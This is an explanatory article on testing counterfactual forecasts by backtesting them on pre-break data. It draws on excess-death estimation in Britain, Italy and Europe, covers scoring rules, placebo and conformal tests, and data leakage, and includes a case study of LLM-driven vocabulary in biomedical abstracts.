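# Testing forecasts of what would have happened without a structural break by backtesting them on earlier data

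## Forecasts of what would have happened, and why they cannot be scored

A counterfactual forecast estimates the values a series would have taken after an event if the event had not occurred. Economists, epidemiologists and political scientists use such forecasts to measure the effects of pandemics, laws, court rulings and new technologies. They subtract the forecast from what happened and treat the difference as the effect. The event is a structural break ("break" for short), meaning a lasting change in the process that generates the series. Nobody can score a counterfactual forecast against its outcome, because that outcome never occurred. Analysts therefore often test the forecasting model on data from before the break, called the pre-break period. In this test, called a backtest, the model forecasts past periods from still earlier data, and the analyst scores those forecasts against what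 happened.

In the week ending 17 April 2020, for example, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted 22,351 registered deaths in England and Wales, the highest weekly total since its comparable figures began in 1993. The ONS reported that this was 11,854 more than the five-year average of 10,497 for that week. The average serves here as a very simple counterfactual forecast that, without the pandemic, the week would have had about as many deaths as the same week in a typical recent year.

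Death certificates mentioned COVID-19 in 8,758 cases, which leaves 3,096 of the 11,854 deaths in the gap to explain. Doctors may have missed the infection in some of these people, and others may have died because the epidemic kept them from treatment. April 2020 without the pandemic might also have brought more than 10,497 deaths, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with the pandemic. The week included Easter Monday, when registrations usually dip, but the Coronavirus Act 2020 allowed registry offices to stay open over the holiday. Some of the 11,854 may therefore be deaths that clerks would have registered a week later in another year.

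### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe the situation with two potential outcomes. For a given week, Y(1) is the number of deaths with the break and Y(0) is the number without it, so the effect of the break is Y(1) − Y(0). In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called the impossibility of observing both quantities on the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In one of Holland's examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The test at the end of the year gives the child's score under the new programme, but no later test can recover the score the same child would have had under the standard one. In a series with a break at a known date, the observed values switch from Y(0) to Y(1) at that date.

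Holland saw two general ways around the problem. The statistical one estimates an average effect over many units rather than the effect on a single unit, by comparing units exposed to the cause with units that were not, preferably assigned at random. The scientific one assumes some kind of sameness, for instance that laboratory equipment would give the same reading today as it gave yesterday. Both rely on assumptions that usually cannot be tested with the data.

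An analyst can use a comparison series, one that the break did not affect, to help construct the counterfactual. A national shock often leaves no such series, so the analyst has to rely on earlier data. *Local mortality estimates during the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* could not use unaffected municipalities for comparison because the pandemic had reached the whole country, though unevenly. It instead built its counterfactual from deaths in the same municipalities in 2015–2019.

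Write Ŷ(0) for the counterfactual forecast. The estimated effect is Y(1) − Ŷ(0), and its error is the estimated effect minus the true one:

[Y(1) − Ŷ(0)] − [Y(1) − Y(0)] = Y(0) − Ŷ(0)

The right-hand side is the error of the counterfactual forecast. Y(1) cancels, so counting the actual deaths more carefully does not reduce this error. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026), a paper on events that affect a whole population at once, starts its analysis of error from this identity.

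The published gap for the April week is 11,854 deaths. If 11,000 people would have died that week without the pandemic, the true effect is 11,351 deaths and the published gap is 503 too high. If 10,000 would have died, the true effect is 12,351 and the published gap is 497 too low. An analyst cannot tell from the series which case is the real one. If a break has no effect, the entire estimated effect is forecast error, but an analyst could not distinguish it from a real effect.

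Real baselines contain errors of this kind. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Italian deaths were already below average in the first two months of 2020, probably because of a mild flu season. The mean of the previous five years was therefore generally higher than forecasts that took those two months into account, and subtracting it from actual deaths would have understated the pandemic's toll.

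The choice of baseline also matters in Britain. In February 2024 ONS replaced its five-year average with a regression model that allows for population growth, ageing and trends in mortality rates, and its *Excess deaths* (2025) describes this as the current method. For the United Kingdom in 2020, the average gives 84,064 excess deaths and the model gives 76,412, from the same count of actual deaths. ONS calls the expected number of deaths a "counterfactual quantity". Its confidence intervals for excess deaths reflect only the uncertainty in that number, since the observed count is known.

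An ordinary forecast, such as one of next month's unemployment rate, can be scored when the figure comes out. A forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction will find out and can correct for it. A forecast of deaths in 2020 without a pandemic can't be scored this way, because that number will never be observed. Each further week of data after the break adds only another observation of Y(1), the outcome with the break. The 2024 revision gave Britain a more careful estimate for 2020, but there is still no observed figure to compare it with.

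### The interrupted time series design

The usual research design for this problem is the interrupted time series, which researchers in psychology and education described in the 1960s as a fallback for when they had no control group. Researchers measure the same thing at regular intervals, note the date of a change, and look for a disturbance in the series at that date. This is better than a single comparison of before and after because the many earlier measurements show whether the series was already rising, and whether jumps of the same size were common when nothing in particular had happened.

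Excess-death estimates use the same logic and are older. *Assessing excess mortality in times of pandemics based on principal component analysis* traces them to American studies of influenza and pneumonia by Collins and colleagues, who used the median of a seven-year baseline period as the expected weekly death rate.

Box and Tiao (1975), in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, supplied much of the statistical method. Neighbouring values in a series tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent can make ordinary drift look like an effect. Box and Tiao therefore modelled how the intervention affects the series over time together with the dependence in the remaining noise. They applied this approach to smog in Los Angeles and to changes in the consumer price index. SAS's *An Intervention Model for Ozone Data*, a worked example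 for users of its statistical software, follows their approach to the smog problem. It removes the seasonal pattern by subtracting from each value the one a year earlier, then fits a regression with intervention terms and lets the remaining errors depend on past shocks. The estimates still vary somewhat with the fitting method.

Much current work uses segmented regression, which fits straight lines or simple curves to the series and estimates the effect from the change in level and slope at the break. The version relevant to backtesting makes the forecast explicit. In Cho's account, the analyst fits a model to the pre-break period only, uses it to forecast each later period, subtracts the forecasts from the outcomes, and averages or adds up the differences. The procedure doesn't assume a shape for the effect, which may come at once, build slowly or fade.

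It depends heavily on the forecast. Cho points out that many different curves can fit the pre-break period equally well and still diverge afterwards. How far they diverge depends on the horizon, which is how far a forecast extends past the end of its training data. An analyst who chooses one curve and computes an interval as if that curve were certain will not see this disagreement.

### What has to hold

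Estimating the break's effect from the forecast requires two assumptions. One is no anticipation, which means that the break did not affect the series before the date the analyst assigned to it. Otherwise, the analyst fits the model to data that already include some of the break's effect and so are not clean observations of Y(0).

Suppose a government announces in March that a fuel tax will rise in July. Drivers fill their tanks in June, which raises demand in the training data, so a model trained on data through June forecasts too much demand for July. Actual sales in July are also unusually low because the tanks are full. Both effects make the estimated effect of the tax too large. Dating the break from the announcement would avoid most of this error. A steady expectation is less of a problem than behaviour that changes as the date approaches. If people had expected some such tax for years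 and behaved accordingly, their behaviour is, as Cho notes, already part of the pattern that the model learns.

The other is the stability assumption, which says that the pattern learned before the break would have continued if the break had not occurred. Holland discussed a strict version under the name "temporal stability", in which the response to a condition does not depend on when one measures it. People rely on the stability assumption whenever they flick a light switch. They credit the switch with the light because the room was dark a moment ago and they assume it would have stayed dark. They would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

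Nobody expects a series of deaths or prices to stay constant in this sense, so the time-series version of the assumption is weaker. It allows the level to change as the earlier trend and seasonal cycle would predict. The assumption applies only to Y(0), so the break itself can change the observed series by any amount. Stability rules out other changes after the break that would have moved the series off this path even if the break had not happened.

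Cho's own application, to handgun purchases after *Heller*, has an example of such a change. *Heller* was the 2008 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down the handgun ban in Washington, D.C. An election later that year brought anxiety about new gun restrictions. People who bought a handgun for that reason would presumably have done so without the ruling, so their purchases belong to Y(0). A model trained on the years before the ruling could not include these purchases in its forecast, because the anxiety had not affected purchases in those years. The estimated effect of *Heller* therefore includes them. The longer the period after the break, the more chances there are for something like this to happen, which is why Cho regards estimates over short periods as more credible.

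### Trying the model on earlier years

Y(0) is observed before the break, so an analyst can test the model on that period. The analyst picks a pretend break within it, trains the model on the data before that date, and forecasts the outcomes between it and the real break. The gap between outcome and forecast is called a placebo effect. A break that did not happen has no effect, so by the identity above the whole gap is forecast error, which the analyst can observe here.

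ONS's published comparison of its old and new methods allows a rough backtest, although the agency did not present it as one. It gives estimates of excess deaths in the United Kingdom for each year from 2011 to 2019, when no pandemic was causing excess deaths. The new model forecasts each month from five years of data ending a year before that month, so it never trains on the year it forecasts. Its absolute errors average about 12,500 deaths a year over the nine years, compared with about 17,200 for the old method, a five-year average.

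In each year from 2016 to 2018, the five-year average was too low by between 23,000 and 25,300 deaths, while the model was never off by more than 3,000. But in 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the age-standardised mortality rate (the death rate adjusted for the population's age structure) fell by 3.9%, the largest annual fall in a decade. The model forecast 34,408 too many deaths that year, while the five-year average, which makes no allowance for population growth, ageing or falling mortality rates, was off by only 6,006.

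These comparisons make the model look slightly better than it should, because the statisticians who designed it already knew how those years had turned out. But an analyst choosing between the two methods at the end of 2018 would have seen that the model had done far better than the average over the three most recent years. In 2019, although there was no structural break, the model did far worse than the average.

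The analyst needs the same quantity, Y(0) − Ŷ(0), for 2020 but cannot calculate it. A backtest gives its values for other years. Using those values to judge the 2020 forecast requires a further argument, and analysts who use backtests disagree about what that argument is and how far it justifies inferring accuracy after the break from success before it.

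## How a pre-break backtest is carried out

The analyst should rerun the entire estimation procedure at each pretend break, using only the information available then, as Cerqua (2026) explains in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*. Using several pretend breaks also shows how stable the results are.

Suppose a city abolished bus fares in January 2018 and has monthly passenger counts going back to January 2003. City officials want to know how many people would have taken the bus in 2018 if fares had stayed. An analyst could backtest a forecast of that number in six steps.

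1. Fix the recipe, meaning every step from the raw counts to the forecast: how many years of data to train on, what to do about strikes and missing months, which type of model to fit and how to set its parameters.
2. Choose the pretend breaks, here January of each year from 2013 to 2017.
3. Train the model only on data from before the pretend break. For January 2013, that means data up to December 2012.
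4. Forecast over the same horizon as in the real task, here twelve months.
5. Record the placebo effect with its sign.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each pretend break.

The recipe stays the same from one pretend break to the next, but the model's coefficients change because the training data change. If the analyst tries thirty recipes on these five years and keeps the one with the smallest errors, some of its success will be luck. One remedy is to choose the recipe on 2013 to 2015 and score it only on 2016 and 2017, though two errors are weak evidence of its accuracy.

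The choice of dates can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An analyst who leaves out 2015 because of a strike is testing the model on calmer years than it may be used to forecast. A backtest of the ONS mortality model would have missed the model's least accurate year if it had stopped in 2018.

Training data can start at a fixed date and grow with each pretend break (an expanding window) or keep a constant length (a rolling window). In the bus example, an expanding window gives the model ten years of data for 2013 and fifteen for the real forecast, so the early backtest errors may be larger than the real forecast's error. A rolling window avoids this mismatch but discards older data.

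The horizon matters because errors usually grow with it. If monthly changes in a series are independent, with standard deviation σ, a forecast that the series will stay at its last value has an error with standard deviation σ√h after h months. At twelve months, this standard deviation is about three and a half times as large as at one month. Cho's placebo check forecasts only one period ahead, from each of the last few periods before the break. Cho notes that this is the least demanding horizon and that a good result there does not guarantee good results at longer ones.

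### Scoring the forecasts

Write yᵢ for the outcome after pretend break i, fᵢ for the forecast and n for the number of pretend breaks. Two common summaries of the errors are:

Mean error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

Mean absolute percentage error = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − fᵢ| / |yᵢ|

The mean error estimates the bias, because misses in opposite directions cancel. The mean absolute percentage error measures the typical size of a miss whatever its direction. It becomes unstable when outcomes are close to zero, since a miss of two deaths in a district with one death is a 200% error.

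The usual formula for percentage error divides by the outcome, but after the real break the outcome includes the break's effect, so it is simpler to divide by the forecast throughout. Excess-death studies often do this. For example, *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches* (Ceccarelli, Dorrucci and colleagues, 2022) divides excess deaths by the baseline.

If the five bus forecasts miss by −2, +1, −1, +3 and 0 percent of the forecast, the mean error is 0.2 percent and the mean absolute error is 1.4 percent. The standard error of the mean is about 0.9 percentage points, so these five results are compatible with a bias of one percent in either direction.

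Many models also give an interval for each forecast, running from a lower end l to an upper end u. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside:

Coverage = (1/n) × the number of pretend breaks with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ

An 80 percent interval should contain about 80 percent of outcomes. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls a model overconfident if its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above. Coverage alone is a poor target because a forecaster can raise it just by widening the intervals.

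The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an interval with stated coverage 1 − α, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval, or 0 if it falls inside)

Lower scores are better. The score is "proper", meaning forecasters have no incentive to report anything other than what they believe. For 80 percent intervals, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds ten points to the score.

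If the bus model's intervals extend 2.5 percent either side of each forecast, they contain four of the five outcomes. Each interval has a width of 5. The outcome with the +3 error falls 0.5 outside its interval, which adds a penalty of 10 × 0.5 = 5 to that forecast's score, so the average score across the five forecasts is 6. Intervals of 1 percent either side have a width of 2 but miss two outcomes, by 1 and 2 points, and average 8. Intervals of 10 percent either side contain all five outcomes and average 20.

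Bracher and colleagues advise averaging scores separately for each horizon. Scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate an overall average, especially for cumulative totals, where errors build up. An analyst who wants the effect on all of 2018 should therefore score whole-year totals as well as single months.

### Ranking the real gap among the placebo effects

Suppose the city's buses carried 9 percent more passengers in 2018 than the model forecast. The largest placebo effect was 3 percent, so by absolute size the real gap ranks first of six. If free travel had no effect, and if the 2018 error came from the same process as the other five, so that every ordering of the six was equally likely, the real gap would rank first one time in six. The general formula is:

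p = (1 + the number of placebo effects at least as large as the real gap) / (n + 1)

Here p is 1/6, or about 0.17, the smallest value that five pretend breaks can give. A gap of either 4 percent or 90 percent would have given the same p-value. To reach 0.05, the analyst would need nineteen pretend breaks, all with smaller errors than the real gap.

The ranking ignores how much larger the 9 is than the 3. A t-test does use the size of the errors, as does a prediction interval built from past errors. If we assume the errors are independent and normally distributed, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.014. But that small p-value depends on the normal distribution being right about rare, large misses, and five errors are far too few to show whether it is.

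If a pretend break starts every month, the placebo effects are not independent, because the windows overlap. Between January 2013 and December 2017 there is room for 49 windows of twelve months, but neighbouring windows share eleven of their months. A strike in December 2014 would lower the outcome in twelve of the windows, so the analyst would count the same shock twelve times. The training data overlap as well, so if the model's estimate of the trend is wrong at one date, it will be wrong in a similar way at the next. A real gap larger than all 49 placebo effects therefore does not justify a p-value of 1/50.

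The 60 months hold only five windows that do not overlap. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, likewise divide the number of periods by the length of the window to get the effective sample size for tests of an average effect. The overlapping windows still help show whether the results depend on the starting month.

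### Conformal tests

Chernozhukov and colleagues propose a test that compares residuals, the differences between a series and a model fitted to it, instead of forecast errors. The test is a form of conformal inference, which judges a new observation by how well it conforms to earlier ones.

The analyst begins with a hypothesis about the effect in every period after the break, for instance that it is zero. Subtracting the supposed effect from the observed values fills in the missing outcomes, as they would be if the hypothesis were true. The analyst then fits the model to the whole series, including the periods after the break, and computes a residual ûₜ for each period. If there are T* periods after the break, the test statistic is:

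S = (1/√T*) Σ |ûₜ|, summed over the periods after the break

Next the analyst rearranges the residuals in time and recomputes S for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose S is at least as large as the original S. If the model's errors are independent, any reordering is allowed. If neighbouring errors resemble each other, the analyst shifts the whole sequence and moves the residuals pushed past the end to the start, which keeps neighbours together.

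If there are nineteen years before the break and one after it, and the final residual is the largest, the p-value is 1/20. A backtest on the same data would reserve many of the early years for training, so it would have fewer errors to rank.

Fitting the model to the years after the break as well as the years before it makes the residuals from all years comparable. A model fitted only to the earlier years also fits their random variation, so its residuals for those years are too small to compare with its error in a new year. In simulations with nineteen periods before the break, 50 comparison series and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that fitting only to the earlier periods moved the actual rate substantially away from 10 percent. Even with 99 earlier periods, fitting only to those periods did worse than their method did with nineteen.

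If the residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the nominal rate, even when the model is wrong. For data with trends and dependence over time, controlling the false-alarm rate usually requires the model to come close to the true pattern as data accumulate, and the errors around that pattern to behave the same way throughout, including after the break.

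Residuals differ from forecast errors because the model has been fitted to the same data it is compared with. A very flexible curve fitted to the bus data would closely follow the 2018 passenger numbers, leaving small residuals and little sign of an effect. Unlike a backtest, the test also does not measure how far a twelve-month forecast tends to be from the actual figures. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend always adding a placebo version, which applies the test to the pre-break period alone and treats its last few periods as if they came after the break. A rejection in the placebo test is evidence against the model or its assumptions.

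### When later information leaks into training

A backtest is informative only if the model uses no information that would have been unavailable at the time of the pretend break. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, examine what happens when this condition fails. They define data leakage as the unintended use, in training or validation, of information that would not be available when the model makes its real predictions.

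For forecasting, Cerqua and colleagues recommend splitting the data by date, so that every test period is later than every training period. Standard machine-learning practice assigns rows to training and testing at random, which works when the rows are unrelated. But when each row is one county in one year, a random split puts some of a county's later years in the training set and earlier ones in the test set. Random k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into k parts and tests on each in turn, has the same problem, and Cerqua and colleagues point out that most user-friendly software uses it by default.

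Cerqua and colleagues measured the damage from leakage on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. One task was to predict whether income per person in a county would fall in a given year. They scored it by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen county where income fell above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.759 with leakage and 0.708 without. For 2009, when the Great Recession cut incomes and a forecast would have been most useful, they scored 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without, which is worse than guessing. Cerqua and colleagues conclude that a small error just after an unexpected break is a warning sign, because it probably means that later information has reached the model.

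Splitting the data by date does not remove every leak. Statistical agencies revise old figures, sometimes using later data, so a backtest on today's version of the 2012 figures may include information that nobody had in 2012. Using the figures as first published avoids this problem, if someone has kept them.

Cerqua and colleagues rule out predictors measured in the same period as the outcome for forecasting, since nobody has next year's unemployment rate when forecasting next year's income. Counterfactual forecasts can use some of these predictors because analysts make them in hindsight. Someone estimating how many people would have died in 2020 without the pandemic already knows that year's temperatures, which the pandemic hardly changed. The backtest can then also use the recorded temperatures for the period it forecasts, because it has to match the real task. Hospital admissions in 2020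 would be a bad predictor because the pandemic changed them, so using them would bring part of its effect into the forecast.

### Leaving out one year at a time

Some published tests leave out a year from the middle of the data and predict it from the years on both sides. Henry, Elagali and colleagues (2022) tested their model of Italian deaths this way in *Variation in excess all-cause mortality by age, sex, and province*. The model estimates weekly death rates by age and sex in 107 provinces. They trained it on data from January 2015 to 25 February 2020 and forecast what death rates would have been over the following six months without COVID-19.

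They removed March to December of one year between 2015 and 2019, fitted the model to the remaining data, predicted the missing weeks and repeated this for each of the five years. They write that this "mirrors" the real task. It does in one respect, because the model is given the first weeks of the year it has to predict, as it was in 2020. But when the missing year is 2016, the model also trains on 2017, 2018 and 2019, so it interpolates between known years, whereas the 2020 forecast had to extrapolate beyond them.

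Suppose deaths fall steadily over five years, from 100 to 98, 96, 94 and 92, and a model predicts each year by averaging the other four. Its errors (actual minus predicted) are +5, +2.5, 0, −2.5 and −5, which average zero. The model then forecasts the sixth year as the average of all five, 96. If the decline continues, the outcome is 90 and the error is −6. Leaving out one year at a time will always give this model a mean error of zero, however steep the trend. In a backtest that trained only on earlier years, every forecast would have been too high.

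In a test by Henry and colleagues, their model's squared error was 0.33 times that of averaging the other years. Both methods used the later years, so the comparison is fair as a test of interpolation. The 95 percent intervals covered 99.1 percent of outcomes, which suggests they were wider than necessary for filling gaps. The test does not show whether they were wide enough for a forecast.

Ceccarelli and colleagues compared three models of Italian excess deaths. They tested two of them by removing each year from 2011 to 2019 in turn and estimating it from all the others. Only the estimate for 2019 used earlier years alone. One model had a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 804.5 and the other 653.5. They attribute the lower error largely to that model's use of deaths from 2020 and 2021, after the break, in its baseline. They could not test the third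 model this way because it includes a term for the risk of death during the pandemic.

Analysts sometimes leave out years in the middle because a test that trains only on the past produces few errors when the data cover a short period. With five years of data, such a test needs the first few years for training and may produce only one or two errors. Leaving out each year in turn produces five errors and shows whether the model has the seasonal pattern right, but it is a poor check on the trend, which an extrapolation depends on most.

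### A case: words in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the reasoning behind excess-death estimates to scientists' vocabulary. They wanted to estimate how many biomedical abstracts had been processed with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They used 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

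For each word they computed p, the share of a year's abstracts containing it, and projected what that share would have been without LLMs. The forecast q for a given year uses the shares two and three years earlier:

q = p₋₂ + 2 × max(p₋₂ − p₋₃, 0)

Kobak and colleagues based the forecast for 2024 on 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it. A word found in 1.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2 percent in 2022 gets a forecast of 1.6 percent for 2024. To be conservative, they gave words in decline a flat forecast, which on average makes the forecasts too high and the estimated excess too low.

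The study compared p, the share of abstracts containing a word, with q, the forecast share, and measured excess use by the gap p − q and the ratio p/q. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as forecast. The more common word "potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points.

They then ran the same calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. This is a backtest in the sense used here because each forecast used the same formula, the same two-year horizon and only earlier data. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. Ratios were less stable. "Ebola" reached 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017, which was higher than the ratio for "delves" in 2024. A large ratio for a single word is therefore not enough to indicate LLM use.

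The number and type of words are better evidence. Kobak and colleagues counted a word as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio passed a cut-off that depended on how common the word was. They found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, the pandemic year with the most. They set the thresholds so that most words in pre-pandemic years would fall well below them, so the low counts in those years are partly a result of the design. The comparison between 2021 and 2024 does not have this problem. Almost all the excess words during the pandemic were related to the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while 379 of the 2024 words were matters of style.

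The backtest covers thousands of words but only a few years, and the same shocks affect all the words in a given year. If 2013 to 2019 are used as the undisturbed years, 2024 ranks first of eight, so the p-value can be no lower than 1/8. A stronger argument than this p-value is that a new disease would not be expected to make authors use the word "delves" more often.

Kobak and colleagues combined excess style words to estimate that LLMs had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts. They had picked those words because of their excess in 2024, and some will have passed the threshold by chance. A backtest of this estimate would also have to repeat the selection, for example by picking the excess style words of 2018 and computing their combined gap in that year.

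A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), reports that "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 percent for human authors. LLMs could have added the word only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Even if they did so every time they were used, they must have been used on at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent, of all abstracts. If the true human figure were 36 percent, this minimum would fall to about 22 percent. An estimate of human usage based on years before ChatGPT now has to extend about three years ahead, so a backtest with a two-year horizon is no longer long enough.

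## First view: past forecast errors measure the error of the counterfactual

One argument for applying a backtest's result after the break is that analysts make counterfactual forecasts the same way they make any other forecast. At the end of February 2020, a demographer forecasting deaths for the rest of the year would have used the same data and model, and so made the same forecast, whether or not a pandemic was coming. If the model had forecast too many deaths in most earlier years, it probably also forecast more deaths for 2020 than would have occurred without the pandemic.

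Jonas Schöley, a demographer at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, made this case in 2021. Schöley treated estimating how many people would have died in 2020 without COVID-19 as a standard forecasting problem, so one could test any model for it on past data. A model whose past forecasts were too high would also set the 2020 baseline too high.

This view applies the stability assumption to the forecast errors. It assumes that the unknown error after the break, Y(0) − Ŷ(0), comes from the same distribution as the errors in the backtest. If that holds, the model doesn't have to be right. The average past error estimates the bias of the counterfactual, and the spread of past errors shows how far off it could be.

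Suppose a model forecasts 50,000 deaths and 55,000 people die, an excess of 5,000. Suppose also that the model's past forecasts were 2 percent too high. Lowering this forecast by 2 percent, to 49,000, raises the excess to 6,000. The 2 percent error in the forecast made the original estimate of the excess one sixth too low. A model that is accurate by ordinary standards can therefore still be too inaccurate to measure a small effect.

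Many analysts now run some check of this kind. *The impact of COVID-19 on all-cause mortality and life expectancy*, a study of a district in South Africa, compared its model's predictions with pre-pandemic deaths not used to fit the model. In *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality*, Krishna, Charpignon and Majumder (2025) chose among models of US overdose deaths by how well each forecast 2019. They call this accuracy their "best proxy" for how credible a model's pandemic-period projection would be.

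### Nine models in 20 countries

Schöley's test used weekly deaths by age and sex from 20 European countries and nine models chosen to represent the published work. Two models averaged the previous five years, one using death counts and the other death rates (deaths relative to population). Three were Serfling models, which combine a trend with a regular seasonal wave. The other four allowed a more flexible seasonal pattern, and two of these also used temperature.

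Schöley cut five test series from each country's data, with starting years from 2007 to 2011. The models trained on about seven years of data ending in February, then forecast the next 45 weeks. This reproduced a forecaster's situation just before the pandemic reached Europe. Depending on the model, forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 to 3.4 percent for annual deaths and 4.2 to 5.9 percent for weekly deaths. The annual errors were smaller because some of the weekly errors cancel over a year.

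Forecasts of deaths based on the average death rate over the previous five years were too high. Death rates had been falling across Europe, so that average was higher than the rate to expect in the following year.

The Euromomo-style model forecast too few deaths. Euromomo is a European network that monitors mortality, and its model trains only on weeks in spring and autumn, when influenza is unlikely, so it underestimates the winter peak. This is useful for monitoring influenza, because the baseline shows roughly how many deaths to expect in a very mild winter. But an ordinary winter includes influenza deaths, so the baseline is too low as an estimate of deaths in 2020 without COVID-19.

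Averaging death counts instead of rates also produced forecasts that were too low, but by less. An average of counts ignores both population ageing, which was raising the number of deaths, and falling death rates, which were lowering it. These trends partly offset each other, and Schöley concluded that adjusting for only one can be worse than adjusting for neither. The offset also makes this model's annual errors look small for whole countries, although its errors within age groups were comparatively large. If either trend had changed speed in 2020, the two would have offset each other to a different degree.

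A Serfling model and a smooth seasonal model, both of which allowed for population size, had little bias. In half the countries their average annual error was between −1 and 0.2 percent. Adding temperature did not reduce the bias.

The models' estimates for 2020 differed in the way their past errors would suggest. The average of death rates, which had forecast too many deaths, gave the lowest excess in 18 of the 20 countries. The average of counts and the Euromomo-style model, which had forecast too few, gave the highest in 13. This supports the view, but only in part. For two models A and B, the difference between their errors is:

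[Y(0) − Ŷ_A] − [Y(0) − Ŷ_B] = Ŷ_B − Ŷ_A

Y(0) cancels, so anyone can calculate this difference after the break. It shows that the models kept their relative positions in 2020, but it contains no information about an error they all shared. For example, all nine models forecast a winter of average severity for the end of 2020. If influenza would have been unusually bad that winter without the pandemic, all nine baselines were too low.

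### Three withheld years

Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, combined 16 models to estimate how many people would have died without the pandemic in 40 industrialised countries from mid-February 2020 to mid-February 2021. All 16 models included a linear trend and a seasonal pattern. They differed in how strongly each week depended on the weeks before it, in whether each month depended on the same month a year earlier, and in whether they used temperature. Kontis and colleagues drew 2,000 simulated outcomes from each model and pooled them, so the final interval reflects both the differences between models and the uncertainty within each.

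They tested the ensemble by withholding the 52 weeks starting in mid-February of 2017, 2018 and 2019 in turn and training only on earlier data. The table gives the results, averaged across countries.

| Withheld year | Bias | Absolute error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 1.8% | 8.5% | 97% |
| 2018–19 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 94% |
| 2019–20 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 98% |
| All three | 1.5% | 8.4% | 96% |

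The coverage is close to the stated 95 percent. Kontis and colleagues describe the forecasts as unbiased, although the error had the same sign in all three years. Three years are too few to show whether the forecasts are biased, because all three signs would match one time in four even if each were decided by a coin toss.

A bias of 1.5 percent would matter little for most of these countries. Across all 40, Kontis and colleagues estimated 1,410,300 excess deaths, an increase of 15 percent. But in Norway and South Korea, the estimated change was below 2 percent, so a 1.5 percent bias could account for most or all of it.

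The test also left out seven countries whose data covered too short a period, including Germany and the United States. The United States had 623,100, or 44 percent, of the estimated excess deaths. Anyone who holds this view has to assume that the errors found in other countries also apply there.

Kontis and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the models with smaller errors in the withheld years. Averaged over all countries and weeks, this changed the estimates by 0.1 percent. That is reassuring about the choice among the 16 models, but the models are very similar. Backtesting an ensemble in which every model has a linear trend reveals little about what estimates a different kind of trend would have produced.

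### Intervals built from past errors

Most intervals for excess deaths come from the forecasting model, so they assume that the model has the right form and that deaths keep varying around it as they did in the training data. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, instead build the interval from the errors of earlier forecasts. They began the work after journalists asked whether a 10 percent excess in Germany in the winter of 2022/23 was unusual.

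They took 22 years of weekly deaths in 23 countries and cut each country's data into eight overlapping seven-year series, each with five years for training and two for forecasting. The first five series supply the errors, the next two test the intervals, and the last covers the pandemic. The method has five steps.

1. Train a model on each five-year period and forecast the next two years. The forecast for h weeks ahead is ŷ = exp(α + βh + s(w)), where β is the trend and s(w) is the seasonal effect in calendar week w.
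2. Compute the error in each forecast week as u = log(y/ŷ), where y is the actual number of deaths. A value of zero means a perfect forecast, and 0.10 means that about 10.5 percent more people died than forecast.
3. Fit a distribution to these errors, letting its width and its lopsidedness vary with the calendar week. Influenza and heatwaves cause irregular jumps in deaths, so large errors are more often upwards than downwards, and winter errors are more spread out.
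4. Turn the distribution into an interval around the new forecast. Each limit is ŷ × exp(q), where q is the matching quantile of the errors, such as the value that 97.5 percent of them do not exceed.
5. Check coverage and the interval score on the two series that supplied no errors.

Suppose the forecast for a week in January is 1,000 deaths and the middle 95 percent of past January errors run from −0.10 to 0.18. The interval is then 905 to 1,197 deaths. If October errors run only from −0.06 to 0.06, the same forecast in October has an interval of 942 to 1,062. A count of 1,100 would be inside the January interval but outside the October one.

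Duerst and Schöley found the following coverage in 2016–2018 for intervals with a stated coverage of 95 percent. The conventional intervals come from a negative binomial model, a common choice for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. The raw quantiles column shows the coverage without the smooth distribution of step 3.

| Season | Conventional intervals | Intervals from past errors | Raw quantiles of past errors |
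|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| December–February | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| March–May | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| June–August | 95% | 91% | 86% |
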